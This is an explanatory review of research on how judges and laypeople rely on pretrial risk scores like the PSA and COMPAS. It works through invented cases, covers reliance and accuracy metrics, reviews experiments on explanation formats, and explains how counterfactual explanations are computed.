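# How explanation format and comparison cases affect human reliance on algorithmic risk scores

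## What does a decision-maker see beside a risk score, and how is reliance measured?

A risk score is a number or grade that estimates how likely a person is to have a given outcome, such as a new arrest or a missed court date. A formula computes it from recorded facts about that person. In many American courts, a judge reads a risk score before deciding whether a defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Child protection caseworkers and clinicians use similar scores. In all of these settings a person makes the decision, so the score matters only through how that person uses it. Reliance is researchers' term for how far someone's decision moves toward the tool's output.

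Along with a risk score, software can list the facts that raised it, describe a small change to the record that would have changed the result, show similar past cases, or present two courses of action side by side. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, describe the hope that people who can see a tool's reasons should be better at catching its errors, correcting for its biases and combining its reasoning with their own. Most of the experiments that directly test this hope date from 2019 to 2024.

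### The Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a good starting point because anyone can look up its formula and follow the arithmetic. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, created it in 2013 from 1.5 million case records from nearly 300 American jurisdictions. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, reports in its *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness* that only about half of those records were usable, because in the others the defendant had stayed in jail or the data had gaps. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use the PSA statewide, and the list of counties in the initiative's *Implementing the PSA* has entries as late as 2026.

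Court staff answer nine questions about the defendant. Two concern age at arrest and whether the current offence is violent. The other seven concern dealings with the justice system: a charge already pending at the time of arrest, earlier convictions for a misdemeanour, a felony or a violent offence, missed court dates in the past two years, missed court dates before that, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. Software turns the answers into points and adds them up separately for three outcomes. Failure to appear in court and new arrest each get a score from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk. New violent arrest gets a yes-or-no flag.

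Take an invented defendant, Martin Cole, aged 27, whom police have arrested for theft. He already had a charge pending. He has one misdemeanour conviction, for which he served two months in jail, and he missed one court date last year. The point values in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) give him these totals:

| Fact about Cole | Points toward new arrest | Points toward failure to appear |
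|---|---|---|
| Charge already pending | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier jail sentence | 2 | not used |
| Misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 1 | 2 |
| Aged 23 or older | 0 | not used |
| Total points | 7 | 4 |
| Score, from 1 to 6 | 5 | 4 |

Cole has two of the four points needed to trigger the violence flag. The conversion from points to scores is coarse. Seven and eight points toward new arrest both convert to a 5, so adding a felony conviction to Cole's record would not change his new-arrest score.

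Scores like this carry real but limited information. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a systematic review of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA, which found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to fail than to a randomly chosen person who does not. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1. The instruments in that review therefore rank about three in ten such pairs the wrong way round, so a careful judge could correct many errors if the judge can tell which cases are wrong.

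### Score, recommendation and decision

The initiative's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* states that the PSA on its own does not direct a judge to release or detain anyone, or recommend any conditions, so Cole's 5 for new arrest does not settle what a court should do. The recommendation comes from a grid that local officials draw up, usually judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and pretrial staff together. One score runs down the side and the other across the top, and each box gives the recommended level of supervision.

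Tuolumne County, California (2024) publishes a matrix in which a 4 for failure to appear and a 5 for new arrest correspond to Release Level 3. At that level, Cole would get court date reminders, a monthly check of his criminal record and a monthly automated check-in. The county prints percentages beside the scores, giving people with Cole's scores a 73% chance of appearing in court and a 55% chance of staying free of arrest. Those figures come from the places where researchers developed and validated the PSA, and the county intends to replace them when it has its own data.

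Another county could give the same man with the same scores a different recommendation. New Jersey's matrix, which Yacoby and colleagues reproduce, ranges from release on the defendant's own promise to the most restrictive options, and its instructions call for no release on a murder charge whatever the scores. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Best Practices in Pretrial* (2021) advised removing detention and money bail from the matrix and not colouring the boxes, especially in orange or red. The initiative's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) requires courts to print all nine answers and report the three results separately. It also recommends, as best practice, expressing scores as a likelihood of success. Even the plainest display therefore involves choices about wording, since the same estimate can be written as "55% likely to stay free of arrest" or "45%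 likely to have a new arrest".

Orleans Parish Criminal District Court's *Public Safety Assessment Bench Card* (2024), a reference sheet for judges in New Orleans, presents the PSA as an additional tool and leaves the judge to decide on release based on the circumstances of the case, knowledge of the law and judicial discretion. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi keep prediction and decision apart because a formula uses only recorded facts. A judge may also notice expressions of remorse or a gang tattoo, may be tired or swayed by a defendant's manner, and may care about deterrence or retribution as well as risk.

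A judge who releases Cole without check-ins may believe he is less of a risk than the score implies. Or the judge may accept the 45% but think monthly check-ins are a poor response to it. That view is defensible, because the official guide to the matrix reports that studies have failed to find that pretrial monitoring reduces arrests, apart from one result for people monitored for 180 days or longer. Researchers who ask participants to estimate risk measure only disagreement about Cole's risk, but a release decision can also reflect disagreement about check-ins, and researchers can't easily separate the two.

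### One defendant, five displays

Here is Cole's case as a judge might see it on five different screens. Cole, the comparable cases, and the second recommendation are invented. The rest follows from the PSA's points and Tuolumne County's matrix.

| Display | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Score only | New arrest 5 of 6, failure to appear 4 of 6, no violence flag |
| Feature attribution | The scores, and the facts behind the 5: pending charge +3, jail sentence +2, misdemeanour conviction +1, missed court date +1 |
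| Counterfactual explanation | The scores and Level 3, and: "With no pending charge, the recommendation would have been Level 2. At age 22, it would have been Level 4." |
| Comparable cases | The scores, and three past defendants with nearly the same record, of whom two stayed free of arrest and one did not |
| Alternative recommendations | Level 3 with monthly check-ins, and beside it Level 2 without them |

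**Feature attribution** lists how much each input raised or lowered the score. For the PSA, the points table already shows this. More complicated models have no such table, so researchers estimate the contributions. SHAP, a widely used method, measures each input's contribution relative to the model's average output. SHAP would show Cole's age as lowering his score, even though it adds zero points in the table, because some defendants are under 23 and get two points. In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) displayed SHAP values in two ways. One group of participants saw every feature in order of importance, and another saw only the strongest feature in each direction.

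**A counterfactual explanation** states which small change to the inputs would have changed the model's output. Software finds one by searching for the nearest record with a different result, but Cole's can be checked by hand. Without the pending charge, his points toward new arrest would fall from seven to four, lowering that score from 5 to 3. His points toward failure to appear would fall from four to three, leaving that score at 4. Tuolumne's grid assigns Level 2 to this pair of scores. Removing only the missed court date, or only the jail sentence, would also lead to Level 2. If Cole were 22, two more points would raise his new-arrest score to 6 and lead to Level 4. Cole is 27 and the pending charge is real, so the explanation describes how the formula treats records close to his.

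Researchers differ over which output a counterfactual example has to change. Yacoby and colleagues ran the full calculation from the nine answers to the recommendation and kept single changes that raised or lowered the recommendation. Ibrahim and colleagues used a risk score from 0 to 10 and showed three examples at a time of changes that moved a defendant across the line between 5 and 6. A judge who reads the Yacoby version learns about local policy as well as the score, because the recommendation also depends on the matrix.

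**Comparable cases** are past cases whose recorded facts are close to the present one. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, class them with other example-based explanations, which they contrast with feature-based ones. A designer has to choose whether to show the earlier defendants' outcomes or only the tool's predictions for them. Predictions show how the tool treats similar records, while outcomes are evidence about the risk itself, though weak evidence when there are few cases. If the true chance of staying free of arrest is 55%, exactly two of three random cases will have stayed free about 41% of the time. If the true chance is 75%, this will happen about 42% of the time. The three cases on Cole's screen may be the most vivid thing a judge sees there, but they can hardly help the judge distinguish a 55% chance from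 a 75% one.

**Alternative recommendations** are further options shown beside the tool's first choice, from the same model or another source. They remind the decision-maker that there were other candidates besides Level 3, but unlike the other additions, they don't explain the score.

### Where the defendants in the experiments come from

Researchers can tell whether a score was used well only if they know what happened to the defendant afterwards. Many take both the defendants and the outcomes from one set of public files, which came from an investigation of COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). A company then named Northpointe sold the tool to courts. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the company labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

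In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the 2013 and 2014 COMPAS risk scores of 18,610 people from Broward County, Florida, kept the 11,757 people with a pretrial score, and matched them with later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a new arrest within two years as recidivism. Among 7,214 defendants with enough follow-up, 61% of those with a medium or high score had a new arrest. Treating a medium or high score as a prediction of a new arrest, and a low score as a prediction of none, is correct for about 65% of all defendants. The error rates differed by race. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among those with a new arrest, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score.

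*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that the two-year file contains over 40% too many recidivists, because ProPublica required two years of follow-up for people without a new arrest but did not apply the matching cut-off date to people with one. The recorded rate of new arrest in the file's 7,214 cases is 45%, and correcting the error would lower it to roughly 37%. Experiments that use the uncorrected data therefore score participants against an inflated re-arrest rate, which makes those who overestimate risk look more accurate than they are.

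Experiments on "COMPAS data" may use a score from a different model. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, trained their own model on six facts from the files. The model had an AUC of 0.68. They selected 300 defendants for the study, and each of the 559 online participants rated 30 defendants under one of six conditions: the profile alone, the profile with the model's score, or the profile with the score and one of four explanations. The profiles included race and gender because a judge would have that information, but the model did not use either.

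### Measuring movement and accuracy

The simplest measure in such an experiment is influence, which Ibrahim and colleagues took over from earlier work by Green and Chen:

influence = (p − b) / (r − b)

Here p is the participant's estimate, r is the model's, and b is the average estimate that other participants gave for the same defendant without seeing any score. Suppose the unaided average is 0.40, the model's estimate is 0.70 and the participant answers 0.55. Influence is 0.15 divided by 0.30, or 0.5, which means the answer is halfway between the unaided average and the model's estimate. An influence of 0 means the participant ignored the model, and 1 means complete reliance on it.

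The baseline is other people's average, so a single value can mislead. Someone who would have answered 0.55 without the model also gets a value of 0.5. These errors cancel out over many participants and defendants, so displays can be compared fairly. The formula is also unreliable when the model's score and the unaided average are nearly equal. With b at 0.68, r at 0.70 and an answer of 0.60, influence is −4. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore excluded cases where b and r differed by less than 0.05.

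Influence contains no term for what actually happened. The Brier score supplies it. It is the squared distance between a forecast f and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (f − o)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If the defendant in the example has a new arrest, the unaided estimate of 0.40 scores 0.36 and the participant's 0.55 scores about 0.20, so moving toward the model improved the prediction. If there is no new arrest, the scores are 0.16 and about 0.30, so the same movement made the prediction worse, even though influence is 0.5 in both cases.

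To compare whole groups, researchers subtract each Brier score from 1, so that higher is better, and average the results into a prediction score S. Someone who answers 0.5 for every defendant always gets 0.75, a useful yardstick for the numbers in this field. The performance gain of a display then places its users on a line between people without the model and the model by itself:

performance gain = (S of the display's users − S of unaided people) / (S of the model − S of unaided people)

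If unaided people score 0.74, the model scores 0.79, and people using a particular display score 0.76, the gain is 0.02 out of 0.05, or 0.4, which means those users got two fifths of the improvement they would have had by copying the model every time. If the model beats unaided people, a gain above 1 would mean that people and the model together did better than the model alone, which is the usual argument for keeping a person in the decision.

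### Appropriate reliance

Good use of a score is selective. Appropriate reliance means following the tool when it is right and one's own judgment is wrong, and keeping one's own judgment in the reverse case. To observe it, researchers ask for an answer, show the tool's output, and ask again. Casolin and colleagues use two rates for this, which Schemmer and colleagues had proposed:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switches to the tool's answer, among those where the tool is right and the person's first answer was wrong.
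- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which a person holds to the first answer, among those where the tool is wrong and the first answer was right.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. A person who always follows the tool gets 1 for switching and 0 for holding, while a person who never changes their own answer gets 0 for switching and 1 for holding.

An invented example shows why both are needed. Participants make 100 yes-or-no predictions about whether a person will be arrested again. Their first answers and the tool's are each right in 65 cases. Both are right in 45 cases, both are wrong in 15, only the tool is right in 20, and only the participant is right in 20. The example assumes that participants never change an answer that the tool shares, and it compares a plain score with the same score plus a persuasive explanation.

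| | Score only | Score with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switches, of 20 cases where only the tool is right | 10 (rate 0.5) | 12 (rate 0.6) |
| Holds, of 20 cases where only the person is right | 16 (rate 0.8) | 8 (rate 0.4) |
| Final answers that match the tool | 74 | 84 |
| Final answers that are right | 71 | 65 |

With the explanation, people agree with the tool in ten more cases but give six fewer correct answers. The explanation led people to make two more switches from wrong to right and eight more from right to wrong, and they end up no more accurate than they were before seeing any score. A researcher who reported only agreement, or only the switching rate, would have called the explanation a success.

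Asking participants for an answer before they see the score also makes the count of over-reliance more accurate. An older practice looks only at final answers and counts over-reliance whenever the tool and the person are both wrong. By that measure, the score-only column has 19 cases. In 15 of them, the participant was already wrong before seeing the score, so the score can account for only four.

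The two rates are harder to apply in court. They require yes-or-no predictions, so somebody has to decide whether a 45% chance of a new arrest counts as predicting one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that choosing such a threshold is a matter of values rather than evidence. The rates also require a known outcome, and nobody learns whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have come back to court. Finally, they require an answer given before seeing the score, but judges receive the PSA's scores before or during the hearing, often with no unaided decision on record to compare with the final one.

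## How far does a score by itself move people's judgments?

Courts rarely record what people would have decided without a score, but experiments can. Researchers give laypeople short profiles of real defendants and compare their judgments with and without a score. The effect of the score alone is the baseline for measuring any benefit of adding an explanation. Estimates of this effect range from almost no shift to a shift of about half the distance between a person's own judgment and the tool's. Much of that variation comes from differences in what researchers asked and how they measured the shift.

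### Yes-or-no predictions

In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) recruited 103 Americans online, most of whom had served on a jury. For each of 50 profiles from ProPublica's Broward County files, participants predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. They then saw a computer program's yes-or-no prediction, with a note that the program is right for 68% of defendants, and could change their answer. The researchers trained this program themselves because the maker of COMPAS does not reveal how it calculates its scores.

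Participants changed 390 of 5,150 answers, or 7.6%. This rate understates the program's influence because in 3,692 cases the participant had already given the same answer as the program and had little reason to change it. In the 1,458 cases where they disagreed, participants switched to the program's answer 340 times, or about 23%. In the other 50 changes, participants abandoned an answer that matched the program's. Accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, but participants would still have done better by copying the program every time.

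In the study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 260 of the 390 changes went toward "no", and they conclude that a prediction of no new crime moves people more than a prediction of a new crime. The imbalance may instead reflect participants' initial answers, which were more pessimistic than the program's, so far more of them could move toward "no" than toward "yes". Relative to the number of initial disagreements, predictions of no new crime did not have the larger effect: disagreements fell by 18% (from 1,149 to 939) when the program predicted no new crime and by 26% (from 309 to 229) when it predicted one.

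Follow-up studies tested groups of 20 people under different conditions. Telling participants after every case whether the defendant had reoffended made no detectable difference to how often they changed their answers. Paying them 20 pence for each correct prediction and deducting 20 pence for each wrong one also made no detectable difference. Paying them 10 pence for every answer that matched the program's, right or wrong, roughly doubled the rate of changes, to between 14% and 16%. With groups this small, the studies could have missed modest effects of feedback or accuracy pay.

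### Accuracy can stand still while estimates move

Vaccaro and Waldo published two experiments in 2019 that seem to contradict each other. In the first, 225 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged 40 Broward County defendants. One third saw only the defendants' profiles, one third also saw each defendant's real COMPAS score, and one third saw the score with a written warning about possible bias against minorities. Their yes-or-no predictions were right 54.2%, 51.0% and 53.5% of the time, respectively, and the group shown the score without the warning did not differ significantly from either of the others. COMPAS alone is right about 65% of the time, but seeing its scores did not measurably improve people's accuracy.

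In their second experiment, Vaccaro and Waldo altered the scores. New participants rated the risk of the same 40 defendants, but one group saw scores up to three points too low and another up to three points too high. The average rating was 3.88 in the low group and 5.96 in the high group. Since the two versions of a score never differed by more than six points, the average rating shifted by at least a third as much as the scores did. Vaccaro and Waldo's own index of this effect, averaged over the defendants, was 57%. Psychologists call the effect anchoring, in which a number that people see first pulls their later estimate toward it.

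*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), which is about a field experiment in college admissions, distinguishes the effect of seeing a score from the effect of the score's value. Most studies measure the first by varying whether people see a score at all. Showing different people different scores for the same case isolates the second. Vaccaro and Waldo varied the presence of a score in one experiment, where they measured the share of correct predictions, and its value in another, where they measured the position of the ratings. A score can shift many ratings without changing the share of correct predictions if most ratings stay on the same side of the cutoff or if the helpful and harmful shifts cancel out. Participants gained nothing measurable from real scores and still followed distorted ones, which is a reason to doubt that people will catch errors.

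### Answering before or after seeing the score

In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) had 531 Mechanical Turk workers read profiles of people whom Pennsylvania courts had sentenced. For each person, the workers estimated the probability of a new arrest within three years and also predicted yes or no. After 14 cases with feedback and no score, they judged 25 with a model's percentage estimate. About half of the workers saw the estimate together with the profile. The rest first answered from the profile alone and could revise their answers after seeing the estimate.

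People who answered before seeing the model's estimate then moved their probabilities an average of 37% of the way toward it, but they changed only 10.2% of their yes-or-no answers. A person can revise a probability substantially without changing the answer. For example, someone who starts at 70% and sees a model estimate of 40% would move to about 59%, which is still a "yes".

Researchers also cannot recover the yes-or-no answer from the probability. Participants predicted a new arrest for 26% of the people to whom they had given a probability below 50%, and only a third of participants consistently used 50% as the dividing line. When Fogliato and colleagues converted the probabilities to yes-or-no answers using a 50% cutoff, accuracy hardly changed, but the false positive rate was 40.8%, compared with 49.2% for participants' actual answers. A study that collects only probabilities could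 therefore make its participants look more lenient than they are.

People who saw the score at the start gave final estimates that were on average 16.1 percentage points from the model's, while those who answered before seeing it finished closer, at 13.3 points. If anchoring depends on seeing a number before forming a view, the opposite would be expected. Being asked for a second answer right after seeing a conflicting number may itself prompt people to revise.

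Fogliato and colleagues describe this as an absence of anchoring, but both of their groups saw the score, so they tested only whether it matters if people see it before or after they first answer. The people who answered first were 18.8 points from the model before they saw any score. The other group was 16.1 points away, which suggests that the score had moved their answers toward the model's too. The result is compatible with that of Vaccaro and Waldo, who gave everyone a score at the start and varied its size.

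Accuracy was almost identical in the two groups, at 57.4% when participants saw the score before answering and 57.6% when they answered first. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses the experiment and finds that the payoff available to a perfectly rational participant differed between the two groups. Similar accuracy therefore does not show that both groups used the score equally well.

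### Six ways to present the same estimate

Green and Chen made a broader comparison of displays in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, running six conditions on Mechanical Turk in March 2019. In one setting, 1,156 people estimated the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. In the other, 732 people estimated the chance that a borrower would default on a loan. Each person judged 40 cases in steps of ten percentage points and earned a bonus based on the Brier score. The models performed about as well as the tools in use, with an AUC of 0.66 for defendants and 0.71 for loans.

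The table gives the pretrial figure first and the lending figure second. As before, a performance gain of 1 means matching the model.

| Condition | What participants saw | Participants | Prediction score | Performance gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The profile only | 191; 112 | 0.750; 0.757 | 0; 0 |
| Plain score | The profile and the model's estimate | 200; 124 | 0.774; 0.802 | 0.46; 0.68 |
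| Default | The same, with the model's estimate already filled in as the answer | 195; 129 | Not significantly different from plain score | Not significantly different from plain score |
| Update | The profile, then the model's estimate and a chance to answer again | 186; 131 | 0.782; 0.813 | 0.60; 0.82 |
| Explanation | The estimate and the features that notably raised or lowered it | 174; 123 | Not significantly different from plain score | Not significantly different from plain score |
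| Feedback | The estimate, then the true outcome after each answer | 210; 113 | 0.751; 0.779 | 0.01; 0.33 |
| Model alone | | | 0.803; 0.823 | 1; 1 |

Showing people only the score produced almost half of the available improvement in accuracy in the pretrial setting and about two thirds of it in lending. Adding the feature attribution in the Explanation condition did not significantly improve accuracy further. Filling in the model's estimate as the starting answer made no significant difference either. Some courts in effect use the tool's output as a starting answer when they treat it as the presumption and require judges to justify departures.

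Update did best in both settings, but in the pretrial setting about two thirds of its improvement over Baseline was already present in people's first answers, before they saw the score for the case at hand. Those answers reached 0.772, compared with 0.750 in Baseline. Green and Chen think that the model's estimates for earlier defendants had trained participants. Training may also explain why Fogliato and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from answering first, since all of their participants had practised on 14 cases with known outcomes.

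Feedback did worst because outcomes are all or nothing. After learning whether the first defendant had violated the terms of release, many participants began to answer 0% or 100%. In the pretrial setting, the share of answers that matched the model's estimate dropped from 42.9% on the first case to an average of 26.4% on the rest. The Brier score penalizes confident errors heavily, so these extreme answers worsened participants' scores. Participants in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' feedback study could not make this shift because they were giving yes-or-no answers from the start.

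These differences are small. Update beat the plain score by 0.008 in the pretrial setting (p = 0.041), which would be weak evidence on its own. But the conditions ranked almost identically in lending, so chance is a less likely explanation. Green and Chen calculate that moving from the worst presentation to the best had the same effect on people's predictions as improving the model's own score by about 3.4% in the pretrial setting and 4.3% in lending.

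Participants' opinions of the model's accuracy did not rise with its actual accuracy on the cases they saw, whichever presentation they used. Green and Chen also tested whether the model influenced people more when its estimates were better. It did in only one of the ten combinations of presentation and setting, Explanation in lending. With Explanation in the pretrial setting, people relied less on the better estimates. These results are weak evidence that feature lists help people decide when to follow a model. In every condition, participants also responded differently to scores for black and white defendants, as Green and Chen had found in an earlier study, although Update narrowed the gap.

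### From an estimate of risk to a decision

Better risk estimates do not necessarily lead to better decisions, because decision-makers also weigh other things. Fogliato and colleagues report that in the Pennsylvania records, judges incarcerated 68% of people charged with drug felonies and 21% of those charged with drug misdemeanours, although the two groups had nearly the same rate of new arrests (47% and 45%). The judges evidently gave great weight to the seriousness of the charge.

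Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether a score changes how much weight people give to risk as well as their estimate of it. The 2,140 participants, all Mechanical Turk workers, considered either pretrial detention or government loans for home improvement. In each setting, some people saw a model's estimate and others did not. About a quarter of participants predicted risk, while the rest decided whether to release or detain defendants or whether to approve or reject loans. Nobody did both tasks, because a question about risk would have drawn the decision-makers' attention to it.

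Green and Chen therefore had to infer how risky each defendant seemed to the decision-makers. They used the average estimate from the people who predicted risk for the same defendant under the same display. They then fitted a curve relating that perceived risk to the chance of detention:

log-odds of detention = a + b × perceived risk in tens of percentage points

If the score changed only people's estimates of risk, a and b would be the same with and without it. But with the score, a fell from −2.74 to −3.88 and b rose from 0.60 to 0.87, so the chance of detention rose more steeply with perceived risk. For a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%, seeing a score lowers the chance of detention from about 28% to 22%. At a perceived risk of 60%, it raises the chance from about 70% to 79%. The effect changes direction at a perceived risk of roughly 42%.

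The overall detention rate fell from 44.5% to 42.1% when people saw the score. Green and Chen used simulations to separate the effect of the change in weighing from that of the change in estimates. In the simulations, the change in weighing reduced detention by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 for black defendants, which widened the gap between them by 1.9 points.

In lending, the score made people more cautious at almost every level of perceived risk. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30% had an 18.8% chance of rejection with the score, compared with 8.7% without it. The score also lowered the average risk estimate from 38.5% to 24.3%, but the rejection rate barely changed, from 22.1% to 23.1%. In simulations, the lower estimates alone would have reduced the rejection rate to 14.9%, but the change in how people weighed risk raised it to 23.2%.

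The inference is weak, particularly for loans, because it assumes that decision-makers absorbed the score as fully as the people who predicted risk, though only the predictors earned a bonus for accuracy. Decision-makers who paid less attention to the score would have kept their higher estimates and their old rejection rate, and in this analysis they would look like people who had become more cautious. Green and Chen report that their data rule out some other explanations, such as greater confidence in the estimates. This objection applies less to the detention result, because decisions there did change, in opposite directions for low-risk and high-risk defendants.

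### Why the measured effects differ

The experiments also differ in what the tool displayed and what participants had to gain:

| Experiment | Tool's output on screen | Participant's answer | Pay beyond the basic fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, main study | Yes-or-no prediction | Yes or no, before and after | None |
| Vaccaro and Waldo | COMPAS score with its label | Risk rating and yes or no | Bonus for more than 65% correct |
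| Fogliato and colleagues | Percentage | Percentage and yes or no | Bonus for accuracy on both kinds of answer |
| Green and Chen, 2019 | Percentage, rounded to the nearest ten | Percentage | Bonus based on the Brier score |
| Green and Chen, 2021, decision-makers | Percentage, rounded to the nearest ten | Detain or release, reject or approve | None |

The display affects which way people switch. In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment, 87% of changed answers switched to agree with the program. Fogliato and colleagues' participants changed their yes-or-no answers slightly more often, but agreement with the model rose by less than four percentage points, implying that about a third of the changes went against it. Fogliato and colleagues suspect this happened because they showed a percentage and left participants to work out which answer it favoured. A court that prints "45% likely to have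 a new arrest" also leaves the judge to work out which answer the number favours.

Pay probably explains less, since Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that rewarding accuracy had no effect. Effort may matter more. Fogliato and colleagues found that the median assessment took ten seconds, even after they excluded the roughly 900 people who failed an attention check. Someone who spends ten seconds on a profile may use the score as a shortcut or may ignore it, and we can't infer much from either habit about a judge who has heard arguments from both sides.

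Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also point out that participants in these studies receive only facts that bear on risk, in the same form for every case. Judges have much more to look at, and a score often has less effect in working institutions than laboratory results suggest. Expertise alone does not remove the influence of advice, however. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts assessed a case, saw an AI system's advice and assessed the case again. On average they moved their assessments 51% of the way toward the advice, compared with the 37% that Fogliato and colleagues measured among laypeople, though on a very different task.

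## Do counterfactual explanations help people use a prediction?

Green and Chen found in 2019 that listing the features behind a score did not significantly improve people's predictions compared with showing the score alone. A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change to the record that would have produced a different result. Some researchers hoped that thinking about such a change would make people examine a prediction more critically. Experiments on re-arrest, stroke rehabilitation and house prices have since tested counterfactuals, but there is little evidence that they help.

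### An explanation for the person who receives the decision

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed the format for people subject to automated decisions. In its example, a lender turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 and says it would have offered the loan at an income of £45,000. The applicant can use this to understand the refusal, contest it if the income figure is wrong, or plan a better application. This doesn't require the lender to reveal how its model works or the applicant to understand it.

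A judge has less use for a counterfactual. Knowing that Martin Cole would have got Level 4 at age 22 doesn't help a judge decide whether Level 3 suits him at 27. The sitting judges in Yacoby and colleagues' study set counterfactuals aside. A counterfactual might still help indirectly, by showing how close a case is to a cutoff or revealing that a model responds to some fact in an absurd way.

Counterfactuals also have a technical advantage over some feature lists. LIME, a common method for producing such lists, fits a simple model around the case and reports which features matter in that model, but these may differ from the features that matter in the original. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) point out in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* that a counterfactual is a direct output of the original model. Anyone with access to that model can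 check the counterfactual by running the altered record through it.

### Finding the nearest record with a different result

Let x be the person's actual record and f the model. The software looks for another record, x′, that solves this problem:

minimise distance(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

*Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) still uses essentially this definition. In practice, many programs follow Wachter and colleagues and replace the strict condition with a penalty:

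minimise loss(f(x′), y′) + distance(x, x′)

Here y′ is the target output, such as "low risk", and the loss is large when the model's output is far from it. The search therefore balances changing the output against staying close to the actual record.

The choice of counterfactual depends on what "close" means. Suppose a model starts at 50% risk of a new arrest, adds 4 points for each earlier conviction and 3 for a felony charge, and subtracts 1 for each year of age above 20. It labels anyone above 50% high risk. A 31-year-old with five convictions and a felony charge gets 50 + 20 + 3 − 11 = 62%. Each record in the table below scores exactly 50%, so the model doesn't label it high risk.

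| Change to the record | Distance in plain units | Distance in scaled units | Facts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two convictions instead of five | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Age 43 instead of 31 | 12 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Four convictions and age 39 | 9 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Misdemeanour charge, four convictions and age 36 | 7 | 2.0 | 3 |

Plain units count each year of age, each conviction and a change of charge as 1. Scaled units also count a change of charge as 1, but divide differences in age and convictions by how much people typically differ on each, which in this example is 10 years and 2 convictions. The nearest record has fewer convictions in plain units but a higher age in scaled units. For the same model and defendant, one reader would therefore learn that the label depends on convictions and another that it depends on age, without either seeing the choice of units that caused the difference.

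Mothilal and colleagues follow Wachter and colleagues in dividing each numeric difference by the median absolute deviation, which is the typical gap between people's values and the median. They count any change of category as 1 because they see no clear way to measure the distance between, say, two occupations. Some common loss functions keep falling as the model approaches complete certainty, which leads the search to extreme records. The researchers therefore use one that stops falling shortly after the record crosses the cutoff.

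Sparsity is the number of facts that stay the same. In scaled units, the record with four convictions and an age of 39 is closer to the defendant than the one with two convictions, but the reader has to keep two changes in mind and can't tell how much each contributed. To reduce the number of changes, Mothilal and colleagues undo small numerical ones after the search, as long as the result still differs from the original.

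A counterfactual that changes only a few facts slightly may still be implausible. Wachter and colleagues note that the techniques used to generate counterfactuals can also find tiny changes that make a model misclassify an input, so a mathematically close record may not resemble any real case. Software that varies each fact independently can also combine facts that don't go together. When Mothilal and colleagues explained a model that predicts income, over a third of the counterfactuals that changed a person's education were impossible, mostly because the person gained a degree without getting any older. Users can prevent some of this by holding certain facts constant or limiting their range. Even a judge, who isn't looking for advice on how to change the record, learns little about how a tool treats real defendants from a comparison with someone who could not exist.

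### Showing several examples at once

Because a single counterfactual can leave out other routes to a different result, Mothilal and colleagues built DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), a free program that produces a set of them. It minimises:

average loss + λ₁ × average distance from x − λ₂ × diversity

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much closeness and diversity matter, and Mothilal and colleagues chose 0.5 and 1. They measure diversity with the determinant of a matrix that holds the similarity of every pair of examples. For two examples a distance D apart, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 when the examples are identical and approaches 1 as D grows.

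In the invented case, the two nearest records in scaled units are the one aged 43 and the one with four convictions and an age of 39. They are 0.9 apart, so their diversity is 0.72, and the total excluding the loss is 0.5 × 1.25 − 0.72, or about −0.10. Pairing the record aged 43 with the one that has two convictions gives a diversity of 0.93 and a total of 0.5 × 1.35 − 0.93, or about −0.25. DiCE would prefer this pair because its total is lower. The reader sees that either age or convictions could have changed the label, but the record with two convictions is slightly further from the actual person than the one it replaces.

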